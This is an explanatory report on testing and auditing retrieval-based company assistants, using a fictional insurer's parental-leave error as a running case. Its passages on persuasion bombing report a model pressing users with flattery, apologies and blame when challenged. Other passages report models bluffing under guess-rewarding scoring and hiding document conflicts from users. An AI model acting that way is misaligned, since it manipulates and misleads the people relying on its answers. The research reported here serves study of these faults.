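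Relying on test results also assumes that the questions are representative. If the people who wrote the handbook write the test, they will tend to use the handbook's terms, which makes the search easier than it will be with a new employee's questions. Random token choice can make the assistant's answer vary when the same question is repeated. If it gets a question wrong 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing when the tester asks once, but only a 17% chance of passing five times in a row.

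### How an average hides a recurring error

A larger test might have 1,000 questions, ten of them about parental leave. If the assistant wrongly answers "12 weeks" to all ten and gets everything else right, it still scores 99%. If leave makes up the same share of the 50,000 real questions, all 500 questions about leave will get a wrong answer.

Two systems can both score 99% when one makes errors at random and the other repeats the same errors. An employee who asked the first system a question twice would probably get the right answer at least once. If the second system gets her question wrong, she and her colleagues will get the same wrong answer every time they ask, and their agreement can look like confirmation.

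Rarer topics may not appear in the test. A random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of missing a topic that accounts for one question in a thousand. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) warn in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that audits of performance across all tasks need care when some tasks are especially prone to failure.

The insurer therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, and a separate set with a few questions on every topic to find recurring errors. If the assistant always gets a topic wrong, a single question will reveal it. A few questions are not enough to show that errors on a topic are rare, since ten correct answers about parental leave show only that the error rate on leave is probably below 26%. The insurer can add questions where a mistake would be expensive, such as cover for earlier illnesses.

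### Writing the questions and marking the answers

The best test questions come from what people have already asked in search logs, emails to the personnel department and calls to the help desk. Staff should remove personal details and sample the questions at random, because complaints over-represent hard cases and frequent questions leave out rare ones. Someone responsible for each policy then writes the correct answer and records the document and version that support it.

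Some questions have no answer in the documents, and others rest on a false assumption. Kalai and colleagues describe another type, in which the correct answer depends on something the user left out. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. At the insurer, the length of an employee's leave might depend on which subsidiary employs her. The test should then give the system credit for asking which one, and count a confident number as an error even if it happens to be right.

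The insurer has to settle such rules before the test. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate why with the dispute over COMPAS, a model that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared how often the model wrongly labelled Black and white defendants as likely to reoffend, and concluded that it was biased. The developer replied that the model was fair because a given score meant the same risk in both groups. The two sides had the same data but disagreed about what counted as a failure. The insurer could have a similar argument over whether "16 weeks" is a failure if the answer leaves out the deadline for applying.

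Markers also make mistakes, and these matter most when the system makes few errors. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and a marker misses a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects 3% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be about 4.5%, and roughly two thirds of the answers marked wrong will be correct. Experts should therefore re-mark a random sample of the accepted answers as well as the rejected ones.

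Many test designers use a second language model to mark answers because it is cheap. Kalai and colleagues note that these models may mark an incorrect bluff as correct. The automatic checker that Abbas and colleagues tested was similarly poor at spotting a changed date. Ordinary code that compares the answer with the expected value is safer for amounts, dates and numbers of weeks.

### Why a public score says little about a company's documents

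Providers advertise their models with scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. These scores help a buyer make a shortlist, but they measure performance on a different task. The questions mostly concern public knowledge, which a model may have learned in training, whereas the insurer's assistant has to find its answers in private documents. The scores also leave out the effects of the insurer's search, access rules and outdated pages. Vadlamani and colleagues make the same point about deployed systems in general, and add that developers can engineer a product to do well on a known test, as Volkswagen did with the emissions of its diesel cars.

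Benchmark scoring rules can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still score that answer below a fair response containing an invented fact. A company that buys the top-ranked model on such a benchmark may therefore get the one that guesses most readily.

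Tests in a professional field give a better idea of what to expect. In 2024, for *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, all of which used RAG on professional legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The rates ranged from about 17% for Lexis+ AI to about 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database.

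These figures don't describe ordinary work in a law firm, because the questions included deliberately difficult ones and some with false premises. Marking also required judgement, and a second marker agreed with the first on about 85% of a sample of answers.

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published a newer comparison in October 2025. Three specialist legal products and ChatGPT received overall scores between 74% and 78%, while lawyers answering the same questions scored 69%. These scores combine correctness with the quality of sources and presentation, so the missing points are not an error rate. They also don't measure how much the technology had improved since 2024, because the products, questions and marking were all different.

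The lawyers' score also lets the insurer compare the assistant with people, who give wrong answers too. The insurer can put the same test questions to its own help desk. If the help desk gets 4% wrong and the assistant 3%, the assistant may be an improvement for questions about forms. But that comparison would miss that the assistant may repeat one mistake to everyone who asks, while help desk staff are likely to make different mistakes.

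### When a system should decline to answer

A system with a high error rate can still be useful if it sends a person the questions it would get wrong. To do this, it needs a measure of confidence that tracks correctness. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that rewards such behaviour. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is greater than a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, its expected score for answering is

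p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than "I don't know" when this is greater than zero:

p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p > t

In the last step, the term pt cancels from both sides. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, as in the usual benchmarks, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

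Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a general benchmark's penalty for wrong answers on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. The insurer knows both, so it can calculate a confidence threshold from the harm. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is c/(1 + c). For the expenses form, c might be 1, and the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% confident. For the heart condition, c might be 99, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% confident.

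Passing a question to a person also involves some loss. If that loss is a, on the same scale, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and a = 0.5, it is 85% instead of 90%.

The insurer can then measure what each threshold would achieve. In this invented example, it has grouped 1,000 test answers by the assistant's confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate if the assistant answers only at this level or above |
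|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |
| 80–94% | 250 | 25 | 3.6% |
| Below 80% | 150 | 60 | 9.1% |

A threshold of 95% reduces the error rate from 9.1% to 1.0%, but sends 400 of every 1,000 questions to a person. The table is useful only if the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. If the 91 errors were spread evenly over the three groups, declining questions would create work without making the remaining answers more accurate.

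Telling the model to be careful may not stop it from guessing, as DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday showed. A deployer can instead ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, use the token probabilities if the provider supplies them, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

### How well confidence tracks correctness

Tests suggest that the confidence a model states is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of difficult academic questions, Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. For every model they tested when the exam was released, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. But they had kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which made overconfidence more likely than it would be on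 questions about a staff handbook.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, used less extreme questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It gave one point for a correct answer, deducted one for a wrong answer and gave zero for declining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. Only three models scored above zero. The others gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though they could have scored zero by declining every question. The models had to answer from memory, so an assistant with good search should do better.

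*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an encouraging comparison of two models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%. The usual benchmark score counts only correct answers, so the older model comes out two points ahead. If each wrong answer loses a point, the newer model scores −4 and the older one −51. Even so, the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

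Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models better at judging when to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested models on questions that had no known answer, lacked necessary details or rested on false premises. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. In 2026, Full Fact complained of similar overconfidence in consumer chatbots.

These results come from different models and kinds of question, and a newer model may behave differently. They give the insurer a reason to measure calibration on its own test set instead of assuming it. Retrieval doesn't remove the need to measure it because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails to produce a confident answer.

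Even good average calibration gives little protection against the insurer's mistake. If the search keeps returning last year's handbook, that document clearly supports "12 weeks", so high confidence is reasonable and the model will give the same answer every time. Confidence can show when a model is uncertain about what the documents support, but it rarely shows when the documents are out of date.

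### What bank supervisors ask of a bought-in model

Banks have had to deal with models they can't inspect for longer than most companies have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They applied the same principles to models from outside suppliers and asked banks to plan for a supplier ending support.

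The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods, but they still advise it to do the following:

- learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance;
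- validate the product, using its own staff or outside experts;
- monitor the model in use and compare its results with real outcomes;
- document and justify any changes it makes to adapt the product.

When it is impractical for a bank to examine the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using measures of interpretability. They also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. This is close to London's position, because good results can support using a model that the bank can't interpret. But the agencies also ask the bank to learn about the design, so they don't treat results as a complete substitute for understanding.

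The new guidance is weaker than these lists may suggest. The agencies say it is not enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also notes that the guidance streamlines what the agencies expect when a bank validates a supplier's model.

More importantly for question answering, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The guidance's definition of a model would fit them poorly anyway, because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies leave each bank to decide, through its general risk management, what controls such a system needs. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies would ask for information about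 banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026, they were asking about AI suppliers, subcontractors, human oversight and plans for failure, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners' questions included whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions and risk levels for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

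In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure. A simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, the question about a heart condition needs stricter controls than the one about an expenses form, even if the same model answers both.

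The OCC's examiners can place each use of AI in one of four risk levels. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors they may consider, including how reversible a decision is, whether anyone can explain the output and where the system came from. The OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose supplier changes it. It does not require a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each level, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

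Some of the suggestions apply directly to an assistant like the insurer's. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC proposes that a bank describe what a system may do in testable terms and specify when it should abstain or pass a question on. For example, a tester could check the description "Answers questions about the length of leave from the current handbook, and passes on questions about individual entitlement", but "Answers questions about leave" is too vague. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC also names invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies as a risk to customers, and suggests that banks verify such statements where the impact is high.

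The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC tells banks that it doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. But existing law still applies, and for some decisions it requires reasons as well as accuracy. An American lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the main reasons. When the OCC measures explainability, it therefore considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that would satisfy such a duty. If a test showed that 999 of 1,000 credit decisions were correct, the lender would have good evidence that the system is reliable, but it couldn't use that result to explain a rejection to an applicant.

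## Do employees and customers notice wrong answers?

Organisations often answer doubts about an opaque system by saying that a person checks its output. At the insurer, that person is usually the one who asked the question. For example, an employee reads that she gets 12 weeks of parental leave, and the company relies on her to notice if the number is wrong.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, as the employee does when she plans her return to work around the 12 weeks. Under-reliance means rejecting a right one, as when the assistant later gives the correct number, 16, but a colleague who remembers the old policy calls the personnel department anyway. His call takes a few minutes, but if everyone called, the assistant would save no work.

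The value of the check depends on how many wrong answers people reject:

share of questions that end in an accepted error = system's error rate × share of wrong answers that people accept

If the assistant is wrong on 3% of questions and staff accept three quarters of its wrong answers, 2.25% of questions still end in a mistake.

The people who need the assistant most have the hardest time checking its answers, because they usually have nothing to compare them with. An employee who knows that leave is now 16 weeks would spot the error, but she has no reason to ask.

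### An insurance assistant in Quebec

In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) had 154 students and employees of Laval University each spend half an hour asking a RAG system questions about Quebec car insurance contracts. The participants rated about 82% of its 3,759 answers positively and fewer than 3% negatively.

In their comments, some of the more knowledgeable participants described serious mistakes by the system. One reported that it had invented an exclusion in the province's standard contract. Another noticed that it had referred to a different, very rare contract. A third got two contradictory answers to one question and said that relying on the first would have led to a wrong decision. Yet the half of the participants who knew less about insurance trusted the system about as much as the other half and were more satisfied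 with it.

We can't tell from the study how many errors people missed, because Beauchemin and Khoury report no independent marking of the answers. Participants also asked their own questions, so the others may never have seen these mistakes. The participants scored 73 on a test of insurance literacy, compared with 54 for the population of Quebec, so ordinary customers may notice fewer errors. But an insurer shouldn't take 3% negative ratings to mean a 3% error rate.

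### What sources and explanations change

A controlled experiment can measure missed errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an invented AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of the replies were wrong. Each reply included an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

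| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Even so, people shown only sources accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and at most 28% of participants in any condition opened a link.

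Participants probably accepted wrong answers more often than they would have for everyday questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The insurer has a similar problem with long-serving staff, who expect to read "12 weeks".

Whether to add explanations depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose an assistant that already shows sources is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. At the rates in the table, explanations would lead people to accept about 63 more right answers and two or three more wrong ones. Adding them is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 24 times the harm of rejecting a right one. By that measure, explanations suit the question about an expenses form but not the one about a heart condition.

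The links in the experiment led to mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. A link to last year's handbook would only confirm the "12 weeks", and so would EvidenT's highlighted quotations. Readers therefore also need to see the document's date and whether a newer version exists.

A wrong answer may be easier to notice when its explanation contradicts it. In one reply, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and participants were more often right when they saw one. Kim and colleagues hadn't varied the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The replies were also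 short, and a contradiction would be harder to spot in a long answer about policy conditions.

### Showing what the search found

Links show the documents a system cites, but not the ones it found and left out or failed to find. In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a display of the whole collection. Their prototype adds a map to a chatbot modelled on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and files. Each rectangle on the map is a topic and each dot is a document. When the user asks a question, the map highlights the documents that the search returned. The user can open them or drag a group of documents into the chat to change what the model receives.

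Fourteen people who had used Copilot tried a plain chat version for 15 to 20 minutes and then the version with the map for about as long. They worked with the invented records of a company with 1,000 employees, on tasks such as summarising its marketing work or finding out who Liam Johnson was. Several employees had the same name, and the chatbot merged them into one person. Ten of the fourteen discovered this by looking at the files in the display. Participants could also see when the search had missed a relevant topic, because the topic stayed dark.

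This is encouraging but weak evidence. All the participants used the plain chat first, so they had already practised on similar tasks when they reached the map. Lee and colleagues analysed what people said and did, but didn't measure whether the map made their final answers more accurate or how much time it added. A display of retrieved documents also can't show which of them the model used. For the insurer, though, a simple list with two editions of the handbook side by side might be enough to make an employee suspicious.

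Participants looked at the documents less often when a question felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple. A question like "How many weeks of leave do I get?" feels simple. Lee and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score so that people know when to check an answer. Other researchers have tried wording such as "I'm not sure, but", or interruptions that make people stop and think. But a signal of doubt will rarely flag an answer taken from an outdated handbook.

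### Arguing with the assistant

A suspicious employee will often just ask the assistant again. Kim and colleagues observed this in an earlier study, in which 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. When its first reply was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases and were very confident (6.2 on a scale of 1 to 7). The researchers then had the participants repeat the tasks with follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong".

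In 44 of 47 repeated tasks, people submitted the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. But a recurring error would also produce repeated answers. Participants in the VizCopilot study also repeated and reworded their questions in the plain chat, mostly without success.

Opening a source worked better. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer in 11 cases despite a wrong reply from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. These counts are only suggestive because the study had just 16 participants, but they are consistent with the larger experiment.

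When a user challenges an answer, the model can also respond with a stream of arguments for it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick, examines how consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the model's replies to consultants who questioned its recommendation.

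The replies first added statistics and analysis to support the original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. One reply included an apology for the confusion, then put the blame on the consultant for not supplying any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

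Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The 72 may be those who tried to check the model's output, as Walsh describes them at one point. Neither summary gives the number of consultants who changed their minds because of these replies, so the finding is more about what the model wrote than about its effect. The blogger Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending the recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. A newer model might change its answer more easily under pressure, but that wouldn't make the answer better evidence.

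The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which fits the results on sources. They also advise companies to have a second model criticise the first one's output. This needs testing on a company's own documents, because the automatic checker that Abbas and colleagues tried was poor at spotting changed dates.

Warning people in advance doesn't seem to be enough either. In an earlier experiment with 758 consultants, BCG set a business problem with a right answer that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Those who used the model did 23% worse than those who worked without it, and the BCG Henderson Institute reports that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output. Adding a reminder to verify below every answer may therefore do little to change staff behavior, whatever its legal effect.

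### What users' reports can tell a company

The personnel department can learn about some missed errors from the few employees who notice and report them. If the assistant gives 500 wrong answers about leave in a year, one employee in five notices, and one in ten of those reports it, the department will get ten reports. These can help it find the cause, but they are a poor measure of how common the error is.

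Reporting can also affect how people see the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments on this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 photographs in which software had supposedly marked human faces. Some only said whether the marks were right, while others also corrected them by deleting and drawing boxes. The researchers told half of the participants that the system was learning from their feedback, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round.

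According to the paper's abstract, correcting objective errors lowered trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. This experiment's results are weaker. People who drew corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly different, and the difference in their accuracy estimates just missed statistical significance. The claim about a system that improves comes from the same researchers' 2020 study, in which the system's accuracy did vary.

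The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants in one group could change the words the software listed as the basis for its sorting, and the choice of those words is partly a matter of opinion. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think people mind correcting plain mistakes more than adjusting a system to their own way of thinking, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

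The system was right 80% of the time in all three rounds, but people who looked at faces thought it became less accurate, and people who read textbook passages thought it became more accurate. So if staff tell the insurer that the assistant has improved since a correction, the department still has to test whether it has.

None of these tasks involved question answering, and participants asked for feedback had to give it, whereas an employee can ignore the button. Still, Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whose feedback seemed to have no effect became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. An employee who reports "12 weeks" as wrong and sees it again the next month may well stop reporting.

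### How long a check takes

Showing sources is the only one of these forms of review for which both the benefit and the added time have been measured. In the experiment with Theta, adding sources to an answer that already had an explanation lengthened the task by about 13 seconds when the answer was right and 23 seconds when it was wrong. It also lowered the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 6 percentage points.

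If the same figures held for 50,000 questions a year, with 3% answered wrongly, staff would spend about 190 more hours and accept about 90 fewer wrong answers, or roughly two hours for each error avoided. That would be a lot of time to avoid an error about train fares, but not much to avoid one about medical cover. The sources would also lead people to accept slightly more of the right answers.

These averages include the three quarters of participants who opened no source. If all the extra time came from those who opened one, checking took them nearly a minute when the answer was right and about a minute and three quarters when it was wrong. Finding the relevant clause in a long insurance policy would take longer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that double-checking can use up the hours that AI tools save. It also cites research from March 2026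 in which the main reason service workers failed to check AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

For the question about the heart condition, the insurer could have a specialist confirm the clause before the customer sees the answer. The comments from Quebec suggest that people who know the subject are better at noticing invented exclusions, but none of these studies measured how many errors a specialist catches or how long checking takes. The insurer can measure both by timing its reviewers on a set of answers that includes some known errors and counting the errors they miss.

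## Why does the same mistake come back, and how is its cause found?

An employee who spots a wrong answer usually tells the assistant first. She types "No, it has been 16 weeks since January", and the assistant uses 16 for the rest of the chat because her message is part of the prompt. Her correction doesn't change the model's weights, and the next colleague who asks starts a new conversation without it. The system then finds the same passages, builds nearly the same prompt and gives the same wrong answer.

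### What happens to a complaint

Correcting a system within a conversation often works, which can make the problem look solved. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 replies that users had objected to in real chats and had two models revise them, with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. Another model judged the revisions, and human annotators agreed with it only weakly on these chats, so the exact figures are uncertain.

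A thumbs-down rating remains on record after the chat ends, but the people who receive it may not be able to act on it. At the insurer, the personnel department owns the leave policy, the IT department runs the search, a project team wrote the standing instructions and the provider controls the model. If only the project team sees the ratings, it may not know that the policy has changed. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, a study of an assistant at the chip maker NVIDIA, that companies often collect feedback without using it to improve the system.

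Somebody also has to decide whether a complaint applies to everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan has a fair complaint, but the next user may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort negative feedback from real chats, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should change the answer for all future users. Similarly, "I get 16 weeks" might be true at only one of the insurer's subsidiaries.

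### Six checks in order

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three failures that can all lead to the same wrong answer but each need a different repair. The search may miss the right document, the right passage may not make it into the prompt, or the model may receive the passage and still answer wrongly.

To tell the possible causes apart, an investigator needs a log of the original question, the rewritten question, the passages found, their ranking and the full prompt. After reproducing the error, it makes sense to check the documents first and work towards the model, because an early fault causes later ones.

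1. **Replay the logged question.** Send the saved prompt to the model ten times, then ask the question afresh through the whole system. If the saved prompt gives 12 every time, a single unlucky random choice can't explain the error. If the saved prompt gives 12 but the fresh question gives 16, the documents, search or instructions have probably changed since the complaint.
2. **Check the source document.** Ask the owner of the policy for the correct answer and look for it in the collection, along with any document that contradicts it. If the answer is missing or wrong there, a better search or model won't help. If it is there and correct, a missing source is ruled out.
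3. **Check whether the search found it.** Read the rewritten question first, since a change of meaning there sends the search after the wrong thing. If the rewritten question is sound but the passage is missing from the results, the fault is in the search or in how the software cut up the document. If the passage is among the results, the search did find it, and the next suspect is the ranking.
4. **Check whether the passages suffice.** Give the final prompt to a colleague who doesn't know the policy. If she can't work out the answer either, the model lacked what it needed. If she can, missing evidence is ruled out, and the cause is in the model or in something else in the prompt.
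5. **Supply the right passage by hand.** Put it in place of the passages the search found and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the answer becomes 16, neither the weights nor the standing instructions prevent a correct answer. If it remains 12, repairing the search alone won't solve the problem.
6. **Vary the wording and repeat.** Ask the same thing in several ways, for instance about "maternity leave" or "time off with a new baby". If every version fails, the original wording wasn't to blame. If only some fail, compare their search results. If the results are the same, the model itself may be inconsistent, since *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that contradictions in what a model has learned show up as different answers to differently worded questions.

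Ten replays may not be enough to reproduce an intermittent error. An investigator needs 9 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once if it occurs 30% of the time, and 29 if it occurs 10% of the time.

### Two ways to arrive at twelve weeks

The table applies the checks to the fictitious insurer. In one case, the old policy file is still in the collection and outranks the new one. In the other, the model receives the right file and still answers 12.

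| Check | Old file outranks the new one | Right file supplied, answer still 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt, ten runs | 12 every time | 12 every time |
| Source document | New policy gives 16, but the old file is still there | New policy gives 16, and the old file is gone |
| Search results | Old file first, new policy ninth | New policy first |
| Final prompt | Eight passages fit, so it contains 12 but not 16 | Contains 16 |
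| Right passage supplied by hand | 16 every time | 12 every time |
| Other wordings | 16 for "family leave", 12 for the rest | 12 for all |

When the old file ranks above the new policy, the model accurately reproduces the text it received. The last check also explains why the old file ranks higher. The new policy uses the term "family leave", so a question about "parental leave" retrieves the old file instead. If the personnel department had tested only with "family leave", the system would have retrieved the new policy, and the department would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

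Similarity search is prone to this fault. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about it. A correction can also rank far below the text it corrects. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software security flaw has been fixed. The search finds the report of the flaw, but the note announcing the fix ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents because it uses different words.

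The insurer can't rely on the model to notice the old file's date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with changes in medical guidance, law, software and the rules of online platforms. When one outdated document was added to medical questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, a Llama model got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. To stop the model from inventing answers, many RAG systems, including the one Bloomberg tested, give it a similar instruction.

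In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept an old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. This made little difference. But when the prompt gave the date the old rule stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. So in the fourth check, the prompt should make clear which policy is in force, as well as containing both policies and their dates.

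The case in the last column should be rarer, since four openly published models followed an up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials. But models differ in how often they follow a document that contradicts what they have learned. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably learned. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own answer more often than the others. Doing so was correct in this test because the documents were deliberately false, but the same tendency would be a fault if a model had learned "12 weeks" and the document correctly gave 16.

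Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. With Gemini and two openly published models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the explanation given to the user. The investigator should read the model's reasoning if the insurer's log includes it.

She can then strip the prompt down to the question and the right passage. If the answer becomes 16, something she removed caused the error, such as a sample answer in the standing instructions or an earlier message in the chat. She can put the parts back one at a time to find it. If the answer is still 12, she can ask the question with no documents. If the model still gives 12, it probably learned the number in training, perhaps as a legal minimum. If it gives no number, it may be misreading the passage, for example because the policy grants 12 weeks in the first year of employment and 16 after that.

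### Where other organisations' errors came from

Search failures and model failures can both be large in the same system. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (June 2025), Choubey, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce invented a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 records, including messages, meeting transcripts and documents. They built the records around the test questions and knew which records each answer depended on, so they could compare models that had to search the whole collection with models that received only the right evidence.

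| Model | Score when searching everything | Score with only the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 62 |

With the right evidence, Gemini gained about 60 points but was still 14 short of a perfect 100, while GPT-4o gained 29 and was still 38 short. Choubey and colleagues call the search the main bottleneck, which fits Gemini's results better than GPT-4o's. A company that knew only the scores in the middle column might switch from one model to the other without learning whether its search or its model was losing more points.

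For each of two models, they also read 50 questions on which the model had scored zero despite having the right evidence. Gemini reasoned wrongly on 32, overlooked part of the evidence on 16 and gave no answer to 2. For DeepSeek-R1, the numbers were 24, 11 and 15. Both models often assumed that people discussing a product's previous release had also worked on it. When asked which customer had the most open bugs, they counted reopened bugs and ignored those that had never been fixed. These questions required combining several records, and the models are from 2025, so a current model should make fewer such mistakes on a simple question about leave.

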